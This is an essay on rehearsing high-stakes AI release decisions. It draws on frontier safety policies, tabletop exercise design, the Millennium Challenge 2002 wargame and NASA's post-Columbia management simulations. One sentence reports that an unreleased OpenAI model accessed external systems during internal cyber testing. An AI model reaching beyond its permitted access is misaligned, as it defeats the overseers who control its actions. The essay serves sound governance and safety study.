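# Rehearsing High-Stakes Technology Release Decisions

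## What is rehearsed when a release decision is rehearsed

Emergency planners, nuclear operators and space agencies all rehearse by simulating decision meetings or emergencies in which people practise roles they hold or may one day hold. A facilitator runs the session and presents a problem, and the participants decide what to do about it. The same method can be used for a release decision, in which an organisation chooses what to do with a technology it has built and could make available to others. The organisation can release the technology, make a restricted release (to selected users only or with some abilities blocked), hold the technology back, or withdraw it if it is already out.

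The companies that build the most capable AI models now face this choice with systems that might help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Many of them have published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for assessing and responding to dangerous abilities in their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covered twelve such policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer undertakes to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Nine policies, though not exactly the same ones, contained conditions for halting a deployment.

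### Why the people who decide get so little practice

Releases are common, but few involve a decision that could reasonably go either way. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could deploy better models more often than ever, and that until then its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. An executive who approved all of those models would have decided only easy cases. That experience is poor preparation for a hard case, and possibly worse than none if it teaches the executive that the answer is always yes.

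On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Critical is the higher of the two thresholds in the 2025 framework. For cybersecurity, it means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The people in charge therefore had a few days to get from test results to a finding with very large consequences, and they reached it without having established that the model had these capabilities.

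Evidence of this sort stays incomplete even with more time. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Time pressure makes the problem worse. Anthropic (2026) reports in the version history of its own policy that one set of evaluations ran three days past a three-month deadline, and that it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Anthropic also concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

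A bad release is also hard to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot switch off the copies.

### The chain from test result to board

A large developer makes a release decision through a series of documents and handovers, and a rehearsal can start at any of them.

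At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, the process starts with automated tests that have cut-off scores fixed in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include outside laboratory studies or expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous behaviour out of the model). If the model is over a threshold, a Safeguards Report then describes the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. Based on this report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other terms of release.

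The group only recommends. The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation in May 2026. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so some of these steps may have changed.

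Anthropic's decision process has fewer formal gates and more readers. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues, usually joined by trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. *Anthropic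 adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trust controls the board and that the company's planned stock-market listing will put increasing pressure on this structure.

The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, not just be informed of it, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The extra check looks well placed, since a company in a race will find this argument the easiest to make.

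Anthropic's five-step procedure is for Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months rather than with each release. When the company publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. But the policy contains no comparable account of the meeting at which a single model is approved or rejected, so anyone designing a rehearsal would have to ask the staff who attends and what information they have in front of them.

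Outside news also affects the two chains differently. Suppose the facilitator introduces new information halfway through a rehearsal, which exercise designers call an inject, by announcing that a competitor has just released a similar model with weak safeguards. At Anthropic, this could change whose approval is needed if participants begin to rely on the comparison. OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but only after rigorously confirming the facts, and only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges it, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Participants need to know these specific rules to rehearse either response correctly.

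Each of the four options has rules or triggers of its own:

- **Restricted release.** OpenAI's framework lists identity checks, limits on use, and a gradual widening from trusted customers to larger groups.
- **Hold.** Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations, both of which concern models past its threshold for automating AI research. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic does not yet match their precautions. Elsewhere it undertakes only to "strongly consider" a pause. A hold can also begin well before release: eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards.
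- **Withdrawal.** Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff record why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Such a list is a natural set of triggers for taking a model back.
- **Release.** Somebody has to approve it. At OpenAI that is the chief executive or a designate, and a model that has reached "High", the lower of the two thresholds, may not go out until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. At Anthropic, approving relevant deployment decisions is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

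### What model tests and incident drills leave out

Rehearsing a release decision shows how the people involved handle test results. For example, a facilitator might give the advisory group a report with a score just under the cut-off and a note that the testers ran out of time, to see how the group responds. Developers already do a great deal of testing, which can be mistaken for rehearsal, but red-teaming a model teaches them about the model and its safeguards. OpenAI decided in 2025 to give safety drills a lower priority and concentrate on continuous red-teaming, which is a sensible way to find holes in safeguards but gives no information about the people who read the results.

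Those readers matter more as the tests become less decisive. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by judging all the available evidence holistically, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not show otherwise. Testing the model again will not show whether two groups of executives would reach the same decision from the same report.

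Incident response is the other process closely related to a release decision, but OpenAI's governance framework treats the two separately. Accepting risk before release ends in a written justification, while incidents fall under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under that plan, a monitoring system, employee, user, regulator or journalist flags a problem, and staff judge its severity and notify the right teams. Responders then contain the problem and look for its root cause, and the company works out whether it must tell the authorities and by when.

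A release rehearsal has to show whether the group would stop a launch when the case for stopping is strong but unproven, and whether it would go ahead when the evidence is good enough. Incident exercises mostly test speed and coordination, because once something has happened, nearly everyone agrees that somebody must act. A company could do well at one kind of exercise and badly at the other. Before a release, nothing has happened yet, and the launch will go ahead on its planned date unless someone makes an effort to stop it. The whole company can see the drawbacks of a delay, but nobody can see the harm it prevented, if there was any.

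Incidents and release decisions overlap. Withdrawing a model usually starts as an incident and becomes a release decision once the immediate trouble is under control. Something similar can happen before launch. The safety measures that eWeek reported in August, including the pause in training, came after an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

### Kinds of exercise

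The usual vocabulary for exercises in the United States comes from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, a common approach to planning and evaluating them that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) last revised in February 2020. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* covers seven kinds. Participants discuss the scenario in seminars, workshops, tabletops and games, and respond to it in drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. FEMA wrote its definitions for emergencies such as floods and attacks, so the right-hand column below adapts them to release decisions.

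| Exercise | What participants do | What it could test in a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear an overview of plans, authorities and procedures | Whether people know who holds the decision, and little more |
| Workshop | Produce something together, such as a new procedure | Whether the group can agree on written criteria for release |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a simulated situation with a facilitator | Whether roles, thresholds and procedures make sense to those who would use them |
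| Game | Make moves under set rules, often in competing teams, and face the consequences | How a developer's choice interacts with those of rivals or governments |
| Drill | Practise one specific function | Whether a single step works, such as convening the board in an evening |
| Functional exercise | Carry out their real management tasks in real time, without moving field resources | Whether the whole chain produces a decision before the deadline |
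| Full-scale exercise | Respond as in a real event, with many organisations and real people and equipment | Whether a developer, its customers and public agencies could carry out a withdrawal together |

A tabletop exercise is the obvious way to rehearse a release decision, which consists mostly of reading and talking, and it is inexpensive. FEMA distinguishes a basic version, in which the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems, from an advanced one, in which scripted messages change the situation and the players' decisions affect what happens next. The basic version suits a group that has never read its own policy together. But it creates little pressure, because participants are in an afternoon meeting, discussing what they would do at eleven at night before a morning launch. A functional exercise gets closer to the real conditions, because participants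 have to write the report, and the chief executive has to read it, under a real time limit.

### Training, testing a plan, and finding unknown problems

The choice among these forms depends on what the organisation wants from the exercise, and organisations often want incompatible things.

A rehearsal meant to train people should improve decision-maker readiness, which is how well the people in charge would recognise a situation, use the right procedure and choose soundly in time. In a case like Astra's, they would need to see that "we cannot rule it out" is itself a result, know that a critical finding requires a halt, and decide while they still have a choice. An executive can leave a pleasant discussion feeling confident without being ready in any of these ways. Training requires repetition, cases where experts broadly agree on what a good decision looks like, and a facilitator who steps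 in when somebody goes wrong.

A test of the plan checks whether the written procedure works when people follow it. The designer picks a scenario that tests particular clauses, such as one where the chief executive is travelling and has not designated anyone, or where the case for release relies on a competitor's model. The facilitator then leaves the participants alone, because stepping in would spoil the test. FEMA's condition for drills also applies here, so the plan must be clear and the participants must know it beforehand. Otherwise the organisers will not be able to tell whether a failure was due to the plan or the people.

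Looking for unknown problems needs an even looser design. The organisers cannot write a checklist for problems they don't know about, and a tight script would lead participants past gaps that nobody had thought of. A game with an opposing team, or a tabletop in which the players' own choices drive the story, leaves room for surprises. However, two such sessions are hardly comparable, and neither gives much of a basis for grading the participants. A company that runs one open-ended afternoon with its executives may well discover that nobody knows who can call the board, but it should not use that session to report that its executives have passed.

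## Writing the scenario and controlling what participants learn

Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, came to think that every exercise needs one priority, such as training executives, testing a policy or building trust between departments. They had started out assuming that one exercise could do all three, and changed their view over the 31 tabletops that they and their colleagues ran between 2003 and 2006 with state and local health departments in 13 US states. About half of these were on smallpox and the rest on plague, anthrax, botulism, flu or an invented disease. Their reason was that different aims require different things of the facilitator. Stepping in to correct a group helps in training but spoils a test, and in a session meant to build trust it may embarrass somebody in front of another agency.

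The team based this advice on experience, drawing on participants' evaluation forms, the team's own discussions and after-action reports, which are written accounts of what each session showed. They changed the format as they went, never ran an exercise with the same department twice, and do not claim that their recommendations are proven. A later review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), found 15 studies with lessons about design, but only six reported enough to satisfy more than half of a standard quality checklist. Like the 2007 paper, the review recommends choosing one main aim early, but that paper is among its 15 studies, so this is partly the same evidence counted again. Most of the exercises the review covers had several aims.

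### From the decision to the opening scene

The writer chooses the decision to rehearse before inventing the story. Dausey and colleagues advise building an exercise around "issue areas". For their flu exercises, they first agreed on four with local officials, including hospital capacity and the use of antiviral drugs, and then wrote an outbreak that would raise each of them. If the writer starts with an exciting plot, participants may get through it without touching the issue that worried the organisation. For a developer like OpenAI, where the chief executive appoints the chair of the advisory group, the issue might be whether that group would recommend a hold that the chief executive plainly does not want. It matters much less whether the dangerous ability is in biology or hacking.

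The objectives come next, and an observer has to be able to see whether participants met them. "Understand the safety policy better" is too vague to observe, so a better objective is "Within 30 minutes of receiving the new finding, the group names the threshold it bears on and the person who can stop the launch". Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed 14 papers on tabletops in computing and found only three that dealt with assessment. One proposed defining the observable behaviour for each sub-goal while preparing the exercise, so that observers could rate it for qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Defining behaviours early also improves the scenario, because the writer can make sure the story includes a moment that calls for each one. Without that moment, observers can learn nothing from a blank on their rating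 sheet.

The starting situation is what participants know and believe when the session opens. RAND's "Day After" exercises (described in a later section) put participants in the aftermath of a crisis, but a release rehearsal has to open while the launch is still on schedule and nothing has gone wrong. In the public health tabletops, small errors such as an outdated hospital name or a disease that developed at the wrong speed could take people out of their roles. An AI company's executives would notice just as quickly if a test report had the wrong layout or named an evaluation the company no longer runs. Chambers and colleagues found support for using real names, a realistic time frame and some ambiguity in the early information.

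One paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues argues that tabletops misrepresent real emergencies because the designer "tames" the problem in advance, giving participants one that has an answer. Participants should do that work themselves. In a release rehearsal, this means giving them the whole 40-page report, with the important caveat wherever the testers would really have put it, instead of a one-page summary that highlights it.

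### The inject list

The writer then lists the injects in chronological order, with the time, recipient, form (such as an email, phone call or news story) and text of each, and the behaviour it should let observers see. In almost all the computing papers that described their format, the injects ran in a fixed sequence. This makes groups easy to compare, but it fails when participants make a real choice. If a group delays the launch at the second inject, for example, a third inject set on launch morning makes no sense. The writer needs an alternative version of that inject, or a rule for what the facilitator says instead.

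Suppose that a company plans to launch a model at nine tomorrow morning, a large customer has already announced that it will use it, and participants have read a report placing the model below the threshold for help with biological weapons. Here is a weak inject:

> 15:00, to everyone. Testers have confirmed that the model gives complete, working instructions for making a nerve agent. What do you do?

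Everybody will say that they would stop the launch. The evidence is certain and arrives in time, everyone has it, and nobody could defend the other choice. The organisers will learn that their executives oppose nerve agents. A stronger inject for the same afternoon would be:

> At 16:40, an outside biologist emails one member of the advisory group. She writes that the model corrected a failed laboratory step for her in 4 of 30 attempts. The company's test had rated that step as beyond the model's ability. A second biologist tried without success. The first biologist can repeat the work with a specialist by Thursday.

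This finding could be a fluke or an early sign of a dangerous ability. It conflicts with a report that the group has already accepted, and it comes so late that waiting for better evidence means missing the launch and embarrassing the customer. Only one participant has it, so observers can see whether she passes it on, to whom, and how much of the detail reaches them. At 17:00 the facilitator asks whether the launch will go ahead at nine and gives the group 20 minutes.

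That last step follows another lesson from the public health tabletops, which is to force specific decisions within a limited time. Dausey and colleagues give the example "Should schools be closed at this point?" and hold the facilitator responsible for making sure the group decides. Otherwise, an ambiguous inject produces an interesting conversation but no decision. Chambers and colleagues add that questions should belong to the jobs of the people answering them, and that designers should consider asking fewer questions to leave enough time for discussion.

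Participants also know they are in an exercise. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, observe that wargames strongly bias players towards action, contrary to reality. In a safety exercise, the dramatic action is to stop the launch, and executives who expect a disaster may hold it because of any odd email. If every worrying inject turns out to be justified, the exercise rewards them for doing so. Some alarms should therefore be false, and over several sessions the group should meet at least one case where the right decision is to release.

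### Who knows what, and who judges the consequences

When evidence in a scenario conflicts, participants cannot tell a deliberate contradiction from a writer's mistake. The remedy is to write down what is true in the story separately from what participants will see. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, does this with two formal models for exercises in which students investigate a cyberattack. One describes the incident, including its events, the objects involved (such as computers and users), the evidence, and the relations among them. The other describes the exercise, including alerts, timeline entries, student tasks, assessment questions, and their relations. Links tie each alert or task to the event or evidence behind it. For the biologist's email, the incident side would record whether the model really has the ability and what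 a repeat test would find. The exercise side would record that one person hears of it at 16:40.

The writer can then decide what each participant knows. In a real release, the testers know things that the chief executive does not, so giving everyone the same pack removes the handovers where information gets lost. But separating people has drawbacks. When Dausey and colleagues brought some participants in at later stages, feedback on those exercises was mostly critical because people felt they had learned less about one another's work. One study in the 2025 review found that groups divided by role could not answer certain questions. On the other hand, people may be less willing to air doubts or risk mistakes in front of certain people. For a test of the decision chain, realistic separation seems worthwhile despite the complaints, particularly if everyone meets afterwards to compare what they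 knew.

Finally, somebody has to decide what follows from the participants' choices, a task exercise designers call adjudication. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish games where players choose from set moves and rules dictate the consequences, from games where players may describe any action and a moderator judges the outcome. Release rehearsals are mostly the second kind. If the group asks the biologist to work overnight, somebody must decide whether she agrees and what she finds. A facilitator who improvises the answer will tend to choose whatever keeps the exercise moving. It is safer to prepare answers to likely requests in advance, based on the record of what is true in the scenario, and to leave the rest to an adjudicator who has no stake in the launch and writes down the reason for each ruling.

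### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge, a military experiment that US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It involved more than 13,500 service members and combined live forces with computer simulation. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains the release of government records. The experiment aimed to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating a regional enemy quickly, in a scenario set in 2007. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

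Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the force opposing the American side, Blue. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which was secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, Van Riper (2002) wrote that the organisers controlled information well. Filters on his workstations hid the true positions of Blue's forces, and he followed the war through briefings, simulated news and visits to his commanders.

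The problem was how the organisers limited Red. Red could not start a significant attack for twelve hours each day, because the organisers lacked the staff for round-the-clock play. The control group refused a request to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, saying that the computer running the deployment software had too little spare memory. Red then struck first and sank much of the Blue fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the losses from the simulation, but the control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the control group chose that number so that Blue could continue.

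From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's subordinate, telling Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and to switch off any that survived. The director refused to let Red use nerve gas. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the controllers had Red write a surrender for two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that Blue had stopped facing "a thinking and adaptive enemy", and that it was hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess a concept.

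*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) is the transcript of a Pentagon press conference at which General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism. He said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The live transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for chemicals to clear, though they would in a war. The fleet had been exposed by accident. Live ships had to keep to certain lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts there too, within easy reach of Red, when the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. He regretted using the words "free play",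 but accepted that much of what Van Riper said was valid from Van Riper's point of view.

Much of this defence holds up. Van Riper acknowledges in his own report that there was a fault in how the simulation handled Blue's missile defences, and restoring a sunken fleet is reasonable when thousands of people are waiting to practise a landing. Joint Forces Command did not approve everything either, as Kernan said that two of its four main concepts were not ready to go forward. But the defence explains why the organisers intervened, while Van Riper's stronger objection is about what they could conclude afterwards. After 29 July, the experiment could show whether Blue's staff could plan a landing and communicate while doing so, but not that the concept would beat an enemy who was free to resist. Van Riper also quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as validating, refining, modifying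 or revising the concept, and did not include rejecting it.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Most of the restrictions had a sensible practical reason, but together they removed the opponent. The same thing could happen in a release rehearsal, even on a much smaller budget. If the group decides at two o'clock to hold back the launch, but the organisers have planned the afternoon around a crisis that follows release, the facilitator will say "let's assume you went ahead". That is fine as long as the record says that the group held back the launch. The organisers also need to write down beforehand which result would count against the policy. Joint Forces Command developed the concepts, ran the experiment and judged it. To avoid the same conflict of interest, a company would do well to give the writing and adjudication to people who neither wrote the safety policy nor run the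 launch.

### Language models as writers and players

Writing all this takes time. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) puts the price of a cybersecurity tabletop run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, and cites US government guidance that suggests at least three months of planning. It proposes having ChatGPT write and run short "micro-tabletops", which a single engineer could do every week. Also in 2024, Hogan and Brennen released Snow Globe, a program in which language models can write the situation and the injects, play the participants and adjudicate. Each player can have a separate history of the game, so players can know different things. Hogan and Brennen got surprise developments by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the adjudicator's instructions. When adjudication went badly, the model often repeated itself or attributed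 plans to players who had never made them.

Adoption has been slower than these demonstrations might suggest. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) still lists model-written scenarios and injects as future work, and suggests small models that run locally so that sensitive material stays inside the organisation. Härer restricts the language model to a narrow task. People set the facts, the order of events and the evidence, and in the test exercise the model wrote only seven alert descriptions. A checking program caught all four planted errors, such as a changed computer address, and found none after the generated text was added. But it does not check the meaning of free text, so an invented detail could get through. In a release rehearsal, one invented sentence saying that the testers considered a finding minor could settle the decision, so a person should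 still read every inject.

Simulated participants are harder to justify than simulated paperwork. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Roles did make a difference in Hogan and Brennen's games between two imaginary countries, where war broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves and 14 of 20 between two hawks. But their role descriptions gave each leader an explicit goal, such as avoiding war at all costs.

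Work from 2026 also suggests that the goals players are given matter a great deal. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had newer models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and according to League and Dawson, 95 per cent of those games involved tactical nuclear weapons. In League and Dawson's own game, the AI players kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which change mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their set-up differed from Payne's in several ways. People writing role cards for a release rehearsal should still be careful, because an instruction such as "your goal is to ship on time" may produce the result that the organisers then report as a finding.

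*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of models with people. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same briefings and options as business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models had apparently stopped predicting the students at all once the story developed, which is when injects take effect in a rehearsal. However, the study used only one student group for each country or organisation, so it cannot show how often two groups of students would have agreed.

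Other experiments point to similar weaknesses. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that no tested model could reproduce people's initial opinions, and that when the models weren't given those opinions, their opinions also changed differently from people's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a group of simulated players can look realistic as a whole while its members do not. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies of strategic games, all of which found some measurable difference between models and people. The direction of the difference varied, with models fairer than people in one game and worse at coordinating in another.

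Better models may not solve this. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) asked models to play people with varied personalities and thinking styles. The simulated people filled in questionnaires much as real ones do. But on a test designed with tempting wrong answers, 49 to 85 per cent of them got full marks even in three runs where some fell for the traps, compared with under 10 per cent of the human sample. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models became more deterministic as they became more capable. A simulated committee whose members rarely misread a report is a poor guide to how a real committee will behave when its members are tired.

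*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using model players to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses, but advises against using them in place of human subjects. Before a release rehearsal, an organiser could use them to run a draft scenario 50 times overnight and look for injects that contradict each other, branches that lead nowhere, and a 16:40 email that every simulated group answers the same way. Models could also play the journalist or the impatient customer on the day, but the executives have to make their own decisions.

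## Putting the real decision-makers in the room and practising dissent

The closest documented precedent for rehearsing a release decision comes from the space shuttle program. NASA's Mission Management Team, a group of senior managers, made the final go/no-go decision for a launch and ruled on in-flight problems beyond the flight director's authority. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA put these managers through 13 simulations in 18 months. They were in much the same position as a developer's leadership before a release. They had to judge evidence engineers had assembled in a hurry, other projects depended on their schedule, and the mission would continue as planned if they did nothing.

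### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with a crew of seven. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers discovered the strike the next day in the launch films. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case based on the accident investigation, the group assessing the damage never got the official status that would have given it clear responsibilities and leadership. Its software predicted damage deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the software usually overestimated damage, although its designers had meant it for much smaller debris.

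The engineers did agree that they needed pictures of the wing, which the US military might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to get them. In one case, a manager named Wayne Hale had already telephoned the Department of Defense when Linda Ham, chair of the Mission Management Team, had the effort stopped. The engineers came to believe that they had to demonstrate a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which was hard to do without having them. Rodney Rocha, the group's co-chair, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

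On 24 January, the engineers presented their analysis to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support to mission control. So many people came that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later, the manager summarised the analysis for the Mission Management Team without showing the engineers' charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but that the analysis did not point to a burn-through. Ham restated this more firmly, saying that no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, so perhaps some tiles would need replacing after landing. The manager agreed. A tile expert then spoke, but people on the telephone line said they could not hear him. Ham relayed his view that there was no danger and asked if anyone had questions. The board found that nobody asked a technical question, and nobody requested or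 offered a minority view. The minutes did not mention the debris. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing everyone on board.

Three days before that meeting, Ham had said there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the flight. She was also due to help manage the launch of the next mission, which would have been delayed if the team had found that foam was dangerous. The rules called for daily meetings, but the team met only five times in 16 days.

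These managers had trained for emergencies, but as NASA (2007) explained in the final edition of its plan for returning the shuttle to flight, the training consisted mainly of briefings and simulations about the countdown and launch, including aborted launches. In those situations the danger is obvious and the team only has to decide how to respond. During Columbia's final flight, the team had to decide over several days whether there was any danger, which it had never practised. In recommendation 6.3-1, the accident board told NASA to train the team on threats to the crew and vehicle beyond launch and ascent, in scenarios with possible loss of the shuttle or crew and "numerous uncertainties and unknowns". The team also had to practise working with support organisations at different sites, including contractors.

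### Eighteen months of simulations

Hale became the team's chairman and announced his plans in September 2003. Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle mission management team gets major revamp* (2003) reported that senior managers would attend in person instead of sending lower-level alternates. The team would gain seats for engineering directors and the agency's head of safety, and it would meet every day. Hale planned a warm-up simulation in early November, a three-day simulation with the space station programme in December, another with international partners in January, and then one a month until the shuttle flew again.

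He also wanted outsiders to coach the managers on how groups make decisions. NASA approached several people, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had written a book about the decision to launch the shuttle Challenger on its fatal 1986 flight. It hired specialists in behaviour and decision-making, and asked Gene Kranz and Glynn Lunney, flight directors from the Apollo era, to study how the team worked. The team also got a large C-shaped table, so that no seat marked anyone as senior or junior.

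The first simulations were poor. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an independent panel that NASA set up to check its response to the accident board, sent members to watch the first live one in December 2003 and several more after that. It found that the early sessions lacked clear objectives and evaluation criteria, and that the organisers did not apply the lessons of one session to the next. NASA later corrected many of these faults. The panel's account suggests that NASA had to learn how to simulate management meetings despite its extensive experience in simulating spaceflight.

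By March 2005, the exercises had become elaborate. One began two days before an imaginary launch of the shuttle Discovery and ran for eight days, with staff at three space centres and NASA headquarters. Harwood (2005), in *Shuttle mission simulation tests post-Columbia team*, described it from inside the control rooms. Soon after the simulated lift-off, cameras and radar picked up two cases of debris coming loose. By the next day there were at least nine, including a possible hit on the front edge of the right wing. The crew, working in a flight simulator, inspected the wings with a laser scanner, with inconclusive results. Photographs taken from the space station then showed unexplained white specks on the tiles. Two days after launch, the managers still did not know whether the wing was damaged and did not expect to know until the sixth day of the flight.

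The designers recreated the conditions of January 2003 quite closely, with ambiguous evidence arriving slowly from several groups while the mission went on, and made sure that the managers would have to act on it. ScienceBlog's *Marathon simulation readies Shuttle team for return to space*, which reprints NASA's account, says that the team had to choose which damage to repair and how, and that the exercise brought in headquarters when someone needed to waive a standard flight rule. Public affairs officers played the reporters at imaginary press conferences. The simulation supervisor said that the previous exercise had been for training the crew, while in this one the crew and flight controllers were there to support the managers.

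The hardest decision was whether to launch a rescue flight. If a shuttle was too badly damaged to land, its crew could wait on the space station for a second shuttle. This would save the crew but, in the task group's view, would certainly end the shuttle programme and might well end the space station too. Technicians at the launch site had practised preparing the rescue flight in March, but managers had still not fully worked through the decision to use it. When NASA asked the task group to close the recommendation in November 2004, the task group asked for more simulations, including one on this decision. It asked again after NASA resubmitted its paperwork in March. NASA held the session on 4 May 2005, and most of the task group members who attended were satisfied with it.

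Without that outside pressure, NASA might have gone back to flying with a well-rehearsed team that had never seriously considered giving up a shuttle. The same could easily happen at an AI company. Executives will find it easier to rehearse adding another safeguard than cancelling the model that next year's revenue depends on, and the staff who write the exercise work for those executives. A company could ask an outside reviewer to choose one scenario that the exercise must include.

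### A favourable verdict and seven dissenting members

On 8 June 2005, the task group concluded that NASA had met the intent of recommendation 6.3-1. NASA met 12 of the 15 recommendations that the accident board wanted completed before the next flight, including this one. The three it did not meet concerned hardware: the tank still shed debris, the shuttle was still vulnerable to it, and the repair methods were not mature enough. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) says that the changes had revitalised the management team, but warns NASA not to let the team's abilities atrophy, as they had before Columbia.

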